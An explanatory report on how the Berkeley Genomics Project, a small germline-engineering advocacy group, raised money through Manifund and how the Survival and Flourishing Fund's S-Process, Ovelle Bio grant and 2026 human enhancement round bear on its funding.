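# The Berkeley Genomics Project's Funding: Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

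## The Berkeley Genomics Project and how the two funding bodies work

The Berkeley Genomics Project is a two-person organization in Berkeley, California, that tries to speed up the development of genetic technology for having healthier and more intelligent children. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Rachel Reid started it around the start of 2025. Benson-Tilsen was previously a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Reid runs the project's events. The project has raised money from the public through Manifund, a website where anyone can donate to a listed project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few very wealthy donors, is also relevant to the project's funding prospects because it opened a grant round for human enhancement in 2026. The fund's lists for its main rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 contain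 no grant to the project.

The project's field is reprogenetics, the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents make genomic choices for their future children. It focuses on germline engineering, which means selecting or editing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting child carries the chosen genome and can pass it on. On the project's public Manifund funding page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, Benson-Tilsen lists the expected benefits as preventing major diseases, longer healthy lives and higher IQ, and adds that parents might be able to nudge personality traits such as kindness or curiosity. "Strong" in the title refers to large effects. Reprogenetics is one form of human intelligence amplification, which covers any method of greatly increasing people's cognitive abilities.

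The founders' ultimate aim is to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Benson-Tilsen thinks the present generation probably cannot make AGI safe, and he uses "AGI" to mean AI that surpasses humans in every way, including scientific creativity. He hopes people can delay AGI until a more intelligent generation solves the problem, and he considers germline engineering the only strong method of amplifying human intelligence that is both likely to work and likely to be feasible soon.

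On the funding page, the founders say they plan to argue publicly for the technology, work out on paper how to build it, help write ethical guidelines and regulation, and bring funders, scientists and entrepreneurs together. The page includes no plans for a laboratory programme. By the time they posted it, they had hosted three expert talks. They held a small conference with six speakers in April 2025, and in June more than 100 people came to their Reproductive Frontiers Summit, now an annual event. They have also published recorded talks, essays on the ethics of reprogenetics and a visual roadmap of the technology. Benson-Tilsen's largest piece of writing is a book-length survey of methods for strong germline engineering. In 2026 the project published the first of about three planned reports on one of those methods, chromosome selection, which builds a genome from individually chosen chromosomes.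 Benson-Tilsen told prospective donors that he had studied the field for three years but had no track record on similar projects, so early donors were relying more on him and his argument than on past results.

### Manifund

Manifund is a US charity whose legal name is Manifold for Charity. Someone seeking money posts a public page describing the plan, the team, the intended spending and the likely causes of failure, and sets a minimum and a goal. If donations fall short of the minimum, the project does not go ahead and donors keep their money. Reaching the goal would pay for the whole plan. Benson-Tilsen said that minimal funding would keep him in an apartment for another month, while full funding would let him hire more help and work instead of fundraising.

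Individuals then offer money, and many leave a comment explaining why. The applicant can reply publicly, as Benson-Tilsen did with most of his donors. The offers become payments once their total reaches the minimum and Manifund's staff have approved the project.

A US charity may spend money only on charitable purposes, so someone at Manifund has to confirm that a project qualifies before money passes through the organization. Austin Chen, a Manifund co-founder, approved the Berkeley Genomics Project as "compatible with our charitable mission of furthering public scientific research". Chen also called the agenda intriguing and wished it well, but the approval did not commit any of Manifund's money.

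Manifund can award larger sums through regrantors, individuals who are given a budget from bigger donors and choose which projects on the site to support. A regrantor's offer can appear on the same page as a private donor's, but it means something different because the regrantor gives up only the chance to fund another project, not their own money.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund," collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had donated through another charity. The fund uses the term "Funder" for the person whose money a round distributes. Tallinn was the only Funder in 2025, but in the 2026 main round many grants also carry the name of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder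 of Facebook.

Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, a nonprofit must have charity status or a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that lacks charity status. Individuals cannot apply until they have an agreement with a sponsor. Companies can apply directly if they have incorporated and opened a bank account. As a result, many entries in the grant lists name both the project and the charity that receives the payment, and a search for a project has to cover both names.

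The application form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a faster, earlier award that makes the applicant eligible for the full round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people known as Speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million for these grants in February 2025. Each Speculator can approve a grant alone, in as little as a week. An application without a Speculation Grant can still enter the round if an evaluator asks for it, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

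The fund treats a Speculation Grant as an advance. If an applicant has already received Y dollars this way, and the full round then recommends a total of Z dollars, the further payment is

max(0, Z − Y).

So an applicant with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a later recommendation of $120,000 receives another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 but receives nothing more. Adding the two published figures would overstate what most grantees received.

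Speculators have a reason to pick well because their future budgets depend on how evaluators judge their recommendations. In the fund's illustration, a Speculator with a budget of $200,000 recommends a grant of $50,000. Evaluators in the next round judge those dollars to be worth 33,000 of that round's most valuable dollars, and Tallinn decides to credit the budget with three times that amount. The Speculator's budget becomes $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000, or $249,000. The Speculator doesn't personally receive this money; the budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how much weight the fund will give to that person's suggestions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Benson-Tilsen a Speculator in February 2025. The role gave him a say over other people's applications but was not itself a grant.

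### The S-Process

The full round uses a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The fund chooses its evaluators, called Recommenders, separately for each round. In 2025 there were twelve, with six in a main track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

For each application they assess, Recommenders enter a marginal utility function, a curve that gives the value of one more dollar to the applicant, depending on how many dollars the applicant already has. The curve normally slopes downward, since the first $50,000 may keep an organization alive and the tenth $50,000 may pay for a nicer office. In 2021, a Recommender could set only the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money became useless, and how the curve bent between them. By 2024,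 the software accepted curves made of several straight pieces, so a Recommender could rate an applicant's first $100,000 very highly and everything beyond it at almost nothing.

The software turns these curves into a provisional list of grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), Recommenders look at the list, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their figures until the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, the Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, and these curves determine how much money each Recommender directs.

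The evaluation is hurried. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in 2021 and 2024, had well over 100 applications to judge and three or four three-hour meetings to discuss them. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024), he compared the work to blitz chess. He read most applications once, and felt most confident when someone he trusted was on a project or vouched for it. He admitted that this favours insiders and did not know how to fix it.

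Once the figures are final, the software goes through the Recommenders in turn. Each gives the next $1,000 to the applicant with the highest value on that Recommender's curves, taking into account what everyone has given so far. This repeats until the money runs out.

To illustrate, suppose two Recommenders, Ada and Ben, have $30,000 each, and three applicants, Orchard, Beacon and Compass, want $30,000 each. To keep the example short, the money moves in steps of $10,000. The table gives the value, from 0 to 10, that each Recommender puts on a dollar at each step.

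| Recommender | Applicant | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Orchard | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Ada | Beacon | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ada | Compass | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | Orchard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Beacon | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | Compass | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Ada first gives $10,000 to Orchard, and Ben gives $10,000 to Beacon. Ada still values the next $10,000 to Orchard most, at 9, so she gives there again. Ben gives his next $10,000 to Compass because he values its first $10,000 at 9 and Beacon's second at 8. Ada then gives her last $10,000 to Orchard, and Ben gives another $10,000 to Beacon. Orchard ends up with all $30,000 it asked for, even though Ben thinks it is worthless, while Beacon gets $20,000 and Compass gets $10,000.

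If Ada and Ben had instead averaged their figures and spent the $60,000 together, Orchard's first $10,000 would have scored 5. Every step for Beacon and Compass would have scored at least 5.5, so those two would have received the whole $60,000 and Orchard nothing. For Orchard to win its grant, Ada only needs to like it somewhat better than the other applicants and have her own money to direct.

But she can't direct more money to Orchard than her budget allows, however enthusiastic she is. If the Funder had given her $10,000 to allocate and Ben $50,000, Orchard would have received $10,000. Ben might also have talked her out of funding Orchard in a meeting.

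The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that the S-Process generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". This is by design, and the recommendations do not represent the average opinion of the group. Zvi says that applicants mostly need to find a champion. Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can disown it by having an asterisk placed beside it, but this does not block the grant. The fund does give some weight to consensus through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that uses the average of everyone's curves. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that the round recommended, or about a tenth. These rules are fairly favourable to an unusual and disputed cause such as germline engineering, provided that at least one Recommender is sympathetic. They also mean that a grant is weak evidence that the evaluators as a group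 approved of the cause.

### Matching pledges and grants outside the process

Applicants can ask for part of their award as a matching pledge, a promise by the Funder to match outside donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* allows rates from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. The applicant names a baseline amount to receive as an ordinary grant, and the pledge covers the next part of the award. With a baseline of $35,000 and a large enough pledge, a recommendation of $100,000 becomes a $35,000 grant and a $65,000 pledge. A Speculation Grant of $20,000 would be deducted from the ordinary grant first, leaving a $15,000 grant and the full pledge.

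Asking for a pledge also improves an applicant's chances. The software first calculates awards without matching, then estimates how much value the outside donations would add and scales up the Recommenders' figures for that applicant in proportion. The increase is larger when the matching rate is low, because a low rate brings in more outside money per Funder dollar. Small private donations count toward a match, but money that comes directly or indirectly from the Funder does not.

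As the Funder, Tallinn has the last word throughout, and he can adjust the final amounts or make grants that the S-Process did not endorse. He also takes part in the fund's Initiative Committee, which is separate from the rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *initiative committee* page describes discussions between Tallinn, the advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters at a time, who approve or reject each grant. The committee seeks out recipients and does not take applications. It refers people with proposals to the S-Process, so a project can apply to the fund only through the S-Process application form.

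## Donations through Manifund and the project's public appeals, 2025 to 2026

When the Berkeley Genomics Project opened its Manifund page in about March 2025, it had no outside funding. Manifund asks applicants how much they have raised in the past twelve months and from whom, and Benson-Tilsen answered "$0 from nowhere", adding that he was using up his "meager personal savings". The answer was still on the page in late 2026, when it was badly out of date.

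Benson-Tilsen wanted money for research contractors, events and up to two years of his own salary. He did not ask for a salary for Reid. He gave no dollar figure in his answers for the minimum or the goal. Manifund releases money only after offers reach the minimum, and the first batch of donations came to $8,060, so the minimum was probably no higher than that. It may have been much lower, since he expected it to cover only one more month in his apartment.

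He also listed funding problems among the ways the project could fail. There might be little philanthropic funding for reprogenetics, he wrote, or the project might not reach the funding that existed, and commercial ventures might not be able to fill the gap. If the project failed, he thought it would most likely produce a few more articles and otherwise "nothing especially useful".

### The first donors

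Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund in mid-March 2025, about three days after Kaarel Hänni posted the first public comment from a supporter. Hänni thought people should keep becoming smarter themselves instead of building an "alien god" and hoping it would be nice to them. Benson-Tilsen thanked Hänni for offering money but wasn't sure he agreed with the strategy.

Rahul Swaminathan gave $5,000, well over half of the first batch. He called the project "an obvious thing to be trying" and thought a plausible alternative to AI might make a pause in AI development easier to accept, but admitted he didn't know how realistic the plan was. Swaminathan says on his Manifund profile that he looks for high-impact projects that bigger funders mostly won't support. This is the only project he has funded there.

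In April, Rafe Kennedy gave $7,000, making him the largest donor at that point. He expected the technology to greatly reduce existential risk if it worked and arrived in time, though he had several doubts about the plan. He had read a good deal of Benson-Tilsen's writing and found it answered many of his concerns, but he had not tried hard to find flaws in the technical case and largely took it on trust. He also thought the founders were unusually likely to stop if they came across a good argument that their work was wrong or wouldn't succeed. He considered giving more, but wanted to keep some money for other ways of reducing existential risk.

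Dusan Nesic, another supporter, also knew Benson-Tilsen, vouched for his integrity and expected him to use the money as well as possible. Nesic wanted his own children to be as smart as he could make them, and told Benson-Tilsen to hurry up. Mati Roy called his contribution "very little money, but symbolic". None of these comments is an independent review of the science, and Kennedy, whose comment was by far the longest, acknowledged not having done one.

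By mid-June 2025 the project had raised $17,900, according to Manifund's *Science & technology* page. The same page listed a documentary about the risks of AI that had raised $204,000 and a musical about AI safety that had raised $16,900.

### From $17,865 to $106,502

The most detailed public record is the payment list on Benson-Tilsen's Manifund account, in a copy from about January 2026. It contains 24 donations to the project, totaling $106,502. The dates are approximate because Manifund displays them in forms such as "4 months ago".

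| Date | Total so far | Donations so far | Largest new donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $8,060 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Mid-June 2025 | $17,865 | 16 | $7,000 |
| September 2025 | $28,012 | 20 | $10,000 |
| January 2026 | $106,502 | 24 | $75,000 |

Donations nearly stopped after the first Reproductive Frontiers Summit in June 2025, with only $120 arriving in July and August. In September someone donated the price of a book, probably the $27 listed around that time. Benson-Tilsen joked that he had briefly taken the message as pressure to buy the book.

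On 15 September he posted a progress report. He listed the summit, the April conference, the project's articles, research on chromosome selection, coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* and some "behind-the-scenes support" for the field, which he did not describe further. He planned more recorded talks and one or more technical papers on chromosome selection. Swaminathan thanked him for the update and gave another $10,000, bringing his total to $15,000. Benson-Tilsen called this "key support", and it was more than a third of what the page had raised by then.

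The $75,000 donation arrived in about December 2025. It was more than two and a half times everything the project had previously raised through Manifund, and it accounts for 70% of the January total. The payment list doesn't name the donor or show whether the money came from a private individual or from a regrantor using someone else's funds. By January, three smaller donations had followed, totaling $3,490. The largest, $2,410, came from a donor whose Manifund profile shows an earlier $250 donation to an experiment on reducing the need for sleep.

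Kennedy's $7,000 made up 39% of the total in June but 6.6% by January. He, Swaminathan and the donor of the $75,000 had together given 91% of the money, and the other 20 donations came to $9,502. Half of all the donations were for $200 or less, and together these would not have paid a salary for long.

Two public copies of Benson-Tilsen's Manifund account show very different balances because their data end at different times. The older copy's data stop in about mid-2025, when he had received $17,865 in donations and withdrawn $9,001, leaving $8,864. By January 2026 he had received $106,502 and made three withdrawals of about $9,000 each, $26,985 in total, leaving $79,517. A withdrawal only moves money out of Manifund, so these figures don't show how much the project had spent or what it had bought.

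### The appeal of December 2025

Benson-Tilsen published *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025) on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites with many readers who worry about AI. He probably posted it in late November or December, since it draws on an essay of his from November and the project's appeal was online by 19 December.

Benson-Tilsen began his discussion of money by thanking "very generous donors", who had already given enough for the project to continue, though he did not say how much. He may well have meant the $75,000 donation, which arrived at about the same time, but the dates are too approximate to show whether it came before or after the appeal. In March he had asked for money to keep the project alive, but new donations would now pay for expansion.

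The longest version of the Berkeley Genomics Project's appeal contains a list of things that more money could buy:

- someone to run the next summit, which would otherwise take time from Benson-Tilsen's research and writing;
- academic consultants to draft safety standards, write research papers and popular articles, and prepare grant applications;
- a video editor for podcast episodes;
- more events;
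- a longer period in which Benson-Tilsen could work before the money ran out;
- some pay for Reid.

The last item reads "Pay Rachel anything ever?", which suggests that Reid had worked without pay for the project's whole first year.

The consultants might seek grants for special projects, two of which concern polygenic scores. These scores combine the effects of many genetic variants into one estimate of a trait or disease risk, and companies already sell them to parents choosing between embryos. Benson-Tilsen wanted an independent body to check whether the scores predict what the companies claim. He also suggested a biobank, a collection of genetic data matched with people's traits, for populations that existing collections cover poorly. He was asking for help with the grant applications, not for the full cost of the projects.

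His list of possible goals also included an open letter, a job board, a bigger media effort and a laboratory project on chromosome selection. He gave no cost for the laboratory project, which went beyond the original Manifund plan of writing, events and organizing.

He also listed reasons not to donate. The team was tiny and "largely unproven", and neither founder had trained as a biologist or geneticist. Regulation blocked much of the field, and the founders did not plan to do much about it directly. Journalists might write unflattering articles about the project or its public donors. Elsewhere in the appeal he conceded that it was hard to say how much progress anyone could make, because biotechnology is difficult and public opinion is hard to judge.

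Benson-Tilsen offered to talk to anyone considering donating more than $1,000. He suggested that people considering more than $20,000 might also support scientific work directly, through a donation or an investment. This suggestion fits his account of the project as an organizer for a field in which other people do most of the science. He also welcomed unpaid help with taxes, regulation, research and writing.

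One LessWrong commenter who had recently interviewed Benson-Tilsen about the project concluded it was worth supporting. Another questioned the health benefits, since most of the relevant diseases occur late in life and the children haven't been born yet. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the argument depends on not being very confident that AGI will arrive within two decades.

People who did not want their names on Manifund could give through Hack Club, a charity for young programmers that also acts as a fiscal sponsor for other groups. The Berkeley Genomics Project's donation form there lets donors add a note and sends them a tax receipt, but it does not show a total. The $106,502 is therefore a minimum for what the project had raised by January 2026, and the gifts most likely to be missing are those from donors who wanted privacy.

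### Progress and fundraising in 2026

In spring 2026 Benson-Tilsen posted another short update on Manifund, announcing that tickets were on sale for the second summit and linking to two new publications. One was the first chromosome selection report, on ways of identifying chromosomes. The other was an essay on how a society could use reprogenetics while protecting liberty and diversity, an approach he contrasted with eugenics. He did not mention donations or spending.

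The second summit took place in Berkeley from 16 to 18 June. Beforehand, Benson-Tilsen, who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum as TsviBT, described himself as its only full-time organizer, with part-time help from one other person. More than 140 people came, up from just over 100 in 2025. Afterwards, 16 people rated how strongly they would recommend the next summit, giving an average of 8.5, presumably out of 10. Only about one in nine attendees responded, and those who enjoyed the summit may have been more likely to do so. The rise in attendance is better evidence of growing interest in the summit.

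Later that summer, Benson-Tilsen posted that the Berkeley Genomics Project was looking to hire one to three people. He wrote that the project was funded by "donations and small grants", that its funding was "not necessarily stable", and that he was raising money again. He did not name any grantmakers or give amounts. The donors he had thanked the previous December had given enough for the project to continue, but not enough to provide a lasting income.

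By then he was the project's only full-time worker. He named Rachel Wallis as a volunteer who ran smaller events. He did not mention Rachel Reid, and it is unclear whether she and Wallis are the same person. The project still had a fiscal sponsor, though he was thinking of renaming the project and setting it up as a separate charity.

The main vacancy was for an operations lead to organize the summit, handle payments and take over as much of Benson-Tilsen's other work as possible. He also hoped to find people for research, policy and media work. New colleagues would start as contractors, like him. He warned that the pay might not be competitive, but he promised at least $60,000 a year and intended never to pay them less than he paid himself.

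Benson-Tilsen also ruled out sponsorship, shares, commissions and contract work from reprogenetics companies, so that the project can stay neutral between companies, and between industry and universities. This should make its judgments about those companies more credible, especially if it sets up the independent check on polygenic scores. But it also means turning away the businesses with the most obvious commercial reason to pay for a reprogenetics conference, which leaves the project more dependent on philanthropy. In March 2025 he feared there might be too little philanthropic money, but by summer 2026 he thought there might be an influx from donors looking for good projects.

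### What can be reconstructed of the budget

The $60,000 minimum is the only salary figure in these appeals. One new colleague at that rate would cost about 56% of everything the project had raised through Manifund by January 2026. Three would cost $180,000 a year, well above the whole amount. Benson-Tilsen would therefore need new money to hire the team he described, unless the Hack Club donations and small grants were much larger than he suggests.

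His own pay is unknown. If he also received $60,000 a year, the two years' salary he originally asked for would be $120,000, and the January total would cover about 21 months of it, with nothing left for contractors or events. The $28,012 that had arrived by September 2025 would have lasted less than six months. On these assumptions, the $75,000 donation would have paid for another fifteen months of his work, which helps explain why the appeal that December was much more relaxed than the one in March.

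Comparable figures are not available for the rest of the budget. In his appeals and updates, Benson-Tilsen did not say what the summits cost, what they earned from tickets, or what he paid contractors. The amounts given through Hack Club and the size and source of the small grants are also missing. A project with a fiscal sponsor normally files no tax return of its own, so outsiders have no separate accounts to consult.

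## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. Its technology could make embryo selection more powerful. In 2026, the fund opened a grant round for human enhancement, with Benson-Tilsen as one of the evaluators. The fund has not published any grant to the Berkeley Genomics Project or to Benson-Tilsen.

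### Searching for a grant to the project

A grant to the project could appear under several names. The project takes private donations through Hack Club, whose legal name is the Hack Foundation. The project's address there includes the name "Biomedical Advancement and Research Institute". Money could also have come through Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind Manifund. A grant for Benson-Tilsen's own work would probably be listed under his name, as the fund's grants to other individual researchers are.

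The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 recommendations, none of them for the project or Benson-Tilsen. Two were for grants through the Hack Foundation, to the Meaning Alignment Institute and the AI Policy Institute. Another was for $90,000 to Manifund as general support for the website itself. In 2025 the fund again recommended money through the Hack Foundation only for the Meaning Alignment Institute ($149,000) and the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000), and it recommended nothing through Manifold for Charity. The list for the 2026 main round has no grant to the project either.

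The fund says its 2024 and 2025 lists include only "most" of the final recommendations. But the 88 recommendations listed for 2025 add up to the fund's stated total of $34.33 million, and those listed for 2024 add up to its stated total of $19.01 million. A grant is therefore unlikely to be missing from the lists, unless the fund also left it out of the totals.

After the 2025 round, the fund also published suggestions for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund's staff simulated how the Recommenders would have spent another $5 million or $15 million. One suggestion would go through the Hack Foundation and another through Manifold for Charity. Both are in the middle of an alphabetical list, far from where the project or Benson-Tilsen would appear.

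Speculation Grants are harder to trace because the fund lists them only for applicants that also received a recommendation in the full round. In 2025 the fund reported $590,000 in Speculation Grants beyond what it later recommended, and seven recipients on the list account for all of it. If other applicants received Speculation Grants but no recommendation, those grants are missing from both the list and the totals. The project could therefore have received one without any public record of it. Benson-Tilsen mentioned "small grants" in summer 2026, but nothing connects them to the fund.

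The fund lists grants from its Initiative Committee and the S-Process together. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations* has a copy of the list from March 2026. Its 2025 entries are alphabetical, and none falls between the BERI-CLTC Collaboration and Catalyze Impact, so neither the Berkeley Genomics Project nor the Biomedical Advancement and Research Institute is among them. The copy breaks off at C, and the fund sorts individuals by first name, so any grant to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would not appear in it.

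The Berkeley Genomics Project did not mention the fund or offer to match new donations in its December 2025 appeal. The project would have had good reason to advertise a matching pledge from the fund if it had held one.

### The Ovelle Bio grant

Ovelle's $667,000 was 1.9% of the money recommended in 2025 and the 18th-largest of the 88 recommendations. Most of the others were for organizations working on AI risk or AI policy. The fund's evaluators may support work outside the Funder's stated priorities, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki.

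Of Ovelle's $667,000, $559,000 came from recommenders in the main track and $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's figures. The freedom and fairness tracks contributed nothing. Speculators had already awarded Ovelle $305,000, the fifth-largest Speculation Grant on the list, so the full round added $362,000. Benson-Tilsen became a Speculator in February 2025, but the fund does not publish which Speculators were responsible for the grant, so his appointment does not show that he had a part in it.

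The 2025 list describes the money as general support and names the company itself as the recipient. Under the 2026 rules, the fund decides case by case whether a company receives a grant or an investment. It has not published which one Ovelle received.

Two asterisks beside Ovelle's name mean that at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the recommendation. Ovelle is the only entry in the 2025 list with two asterisks, and only one other entry, a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology, has one. The fund does not identify the objectors or give their reasons. They may have opposed the technology or thought that a company should raise its money from investors.

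The Recommenders in the freedom and fairness tracks may have given Ovelle zeros just because they preferred other applicants, so the zeros are not necessarily further objections. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averaged all twelve Recommenders' figures, gave Ovelle about 3% of its budget, more than Ovelle's share of the whole round. Ovelle therefore did fairly well on average, although a few very high scores could have pulled that average up.

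### How Ovelle's work relates to reprogenetics

Ovelle works on in vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells. According to the Foresight Institute's *Travis Potter*, Potter, who had worked in finance, co-founded the company after he and his wife had trouble conceiving their second child. His scientific partner, Merrick Pierson Smela, came from the Harvard laboratory of geneticist George Church, who now advises Ovelle, according to the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*.

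On the Nucleate Podcast, Potter and Smela discussed helping people who cannot use ordinary IVF, such as cancer survivors and women with few remaining eggs. They eventually want to offer everyone an alternative to IVF that produces unlimited eggs from a simple tissue sample, without hormone treatment or surgery.

Ovelle describes its method in *What makes a good egg*. A usable egg needs the right number of chromosomes, enough stored material to support an embryo, and the right epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Ovelle uses regulatory factors, which turn genes on and off, to push stem cells through the main steps of egg development. The cells have to lose their old epigenetic marks and go through meiosis, the type of cell division that halves the number of chromosomes. Follicles, the structures in which eggs mature, also have to form and grow.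 Ovelle says it needs only weeks, and sometimes days, for stages that take others months.

To reduce harmful mutations, a laboratory could sequence several stem cell lines and use the best one, then test the resulting embryos. Ovelle aims to make eggs that are safer than natural ones, more than 30% of which have the wrong number of chromosomes, but it has not yet done so. In 2016, researchers made mouse eggs from skin cells, and those eggs produced healthy pups. Human eggs have proved harder to make. Conception, a rival company, reported in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had made immature human eggs inside miniature ovaries grown from blood cells, but it had not yet brought them to maturity.

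For reprogenetics, the main attraction of making eggs from stem cells is the number of eggs. A woman's ovaries typically release only about 400 mature eggs in her lifetime (Cross 2025, *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish*). With many more eggs, parents could choose from many more embryos. If polygenic scores for a trait follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 10 embryos would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the trait itself would change by less than the score because the score is an imperfect predictor. Stem cells would also let a laboratory edit a cell line and check the result before making any eggs.

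Potter and Smela present Ovelle as a fertility company, not as a way to have more intelligent children. In its December appeal, the Berkeley Genomics Project mentioned companies working on in vitro gametogenesis, embryo selection and embryo editing, and said that for the most part it had neither the ability nor any plans to speed up such work itself. Ovelle's grant supports a technology that would be very useful for the project's aims, but the Recommenders who backed the grant may have cared only about infertility.

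### The 2026 round for human enhancement

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three themed rounds to its main one, on climate change, animal welfare, and Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment (HSEE). The organizers wanted to support causes that might not have received funding in earlier rounds. The fund estimated that it would distribute $2 million to $4 million in the HSEE round, with Tallinn as the Funder. Even the lower figure is nearly 19 times what the Berkeley Genomics Project had raised through Manifund by January 2026. The final total could exceed the estimate, as it did in both main rounds of 2023 and the main round of 2024, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and again in 2025.

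To make the case for the round, the fund's organizers note that people already enhance their bodies and minds with ordinary inventions such as clothing, eyeglasses and antibiotics. They also warn that AI could replace the human species entirely. They expect demand for intelligence to remain high, partly because people need it to fight disease, and argue that enhancing human intelligence would give people another way to keep pace with AI, "both economically and ecologically". Benson-Tilsen's argument differs somewhat, since he mainly wants more intelligent people to work out how to make AGI safe.

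The round was open to technical research on enhancement and to philosophical research on how people should use it. Genetics was one of several possible subjects. The fund sought Recommenders with expertise in stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces, brain preservation and scanning, and AI-related human improvement.

Charities and companies could apply until 8 July 2026, and Speculators had until 22 July to approve Speculation Grants for the round. Speculators could also move an application into the HSEE round if they thought it had a better chance there. By default, grantees must release their intellectual property openly, which could discourage companies that rely on patents.

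Applicants also had to complete the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application*. It includes questions about which human ability the project would enhance, what the applicant expected to achieve within 12 months, and how they were planning for fair access. For fair access, the fund suggested, for example, consulting disability advocates or setting quotas for reaching particular communities.

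### Benson-Tilsen's role as a Recommender

Before the deadline, Benson-Tilsen announced that he would be one of several Recommenders for the HSEE round. He told potential applicants that he did not have final power over grants and could not promise anyone money. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts, and the other Recommenders direct their own shares.

Even so, one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough to win a grant, and the fund's rules allow Recommenders to invite organizations to apply. If four Recommenders had equal weight in a round of $2 million to $4 million, each would direct between $500,000 and $1 million. The fund's announcement does not give the actual number of Recommenders.

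Benson-Tilsen encouraged applicants to contact him, and thought he was fairly unlikely to recommend a project without speaking to the people behind it. He was mainly looking for ways to let people become geniuses if they wanted to, but would also consider projects with a reasonable chance of producing a small but real increase in intelligence. His ideal application would explain how a technology could work, lay out the path to building it, identify the main obstacles and propose work on them. He acknowledged that this standard was unrealistic and that a good application might meet only part of it.

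He gave the most detail on reprogenetics. Researchers can look for genetic variants that are more common in people with high measured intelligence, without first having to understand how the brain produces it. He conceded that reprogenetics can benefit only future children and that it is harder to improve through repeated trials than engineering methods are. The scientific areas he listed were:

- reproductive epigenetics, including growing eggs and sperm in the laboratory, as Ovelle is trying to do;
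- chromosome engineering, such as sorting chromosomes and moving them between cells;
- microfluidics, the handling of cells and tiny amounts of liquid in miniature devices;
- cell engineering, including gene editing and DNA repair;
- statistical genetics, which is used to connect genetic variants with traits.

He was more doubtful about methods that would work on living adults. He was unsure how brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, so he wanted studies of that question. Gene editing in adult brains would require a way to deliver the editing tools to enough cells, and he suspected the gains would be small because the brain had already developed. He worried that reprogramming brain cells into a more childlike state could damage existing mental structures and cause mental illness. He would not support brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings on a computer)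 unless someone first changed his mind about its dangers. AI tools for improving human thinking were possible in principle but would have to meet a high burden of proof.

Benson-Tilsen was also open to work outside the laboratory, including advocacy, fundraising, conferences, expert reports and research on regulation. These are close to the Berkeley Genomics Project's own activities. If the project had applied, he would have had to judge his own organization or step aside. The announcement for the 2026 rounds covers some of what Recommenders may do but does not include a conflict-of-interest rule, though the fund may have one elsewhere. There is no public evidence that the project applied.

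The fund expected to announce its HSEE recommendations by the end of November 2026 and pay the grants by the end of March 2027. Searches in early December found no published results, so it is not yet known which projects Benson-Tilsen and the other Recommenders chose. Some applicants may already have received money, because the fund usually pays Speculation Grants within a month of approving them.

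## Whether money for reducing AI risk should go to human enhancement

Benson-Tilsen and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both connect human enhancement with AI risk, but he wants smarter people to make AGI safe, while the fund wants humans to keep pace with AI. He told a donor on Manifund that ten geniuses in a basement could at least in principle solve the technical problem, whereas stopping AI research means dealing with huge numbers of people.

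Reprogenetics is poorly suited to helping people keep pace with AI. A few brilliant researchers can't keep a whole workforce competitive, and most of the people who will be working over the next few decades have already been born. AI systems also improve much faster than children grow up. The fund's argument makes more sense for methods that work on adults, such as brain-computer interfaces, which its enhancement round also covered. The case for the Berkeley Genomics Project therefore rests mainly on Benson-Tilsen's argument.

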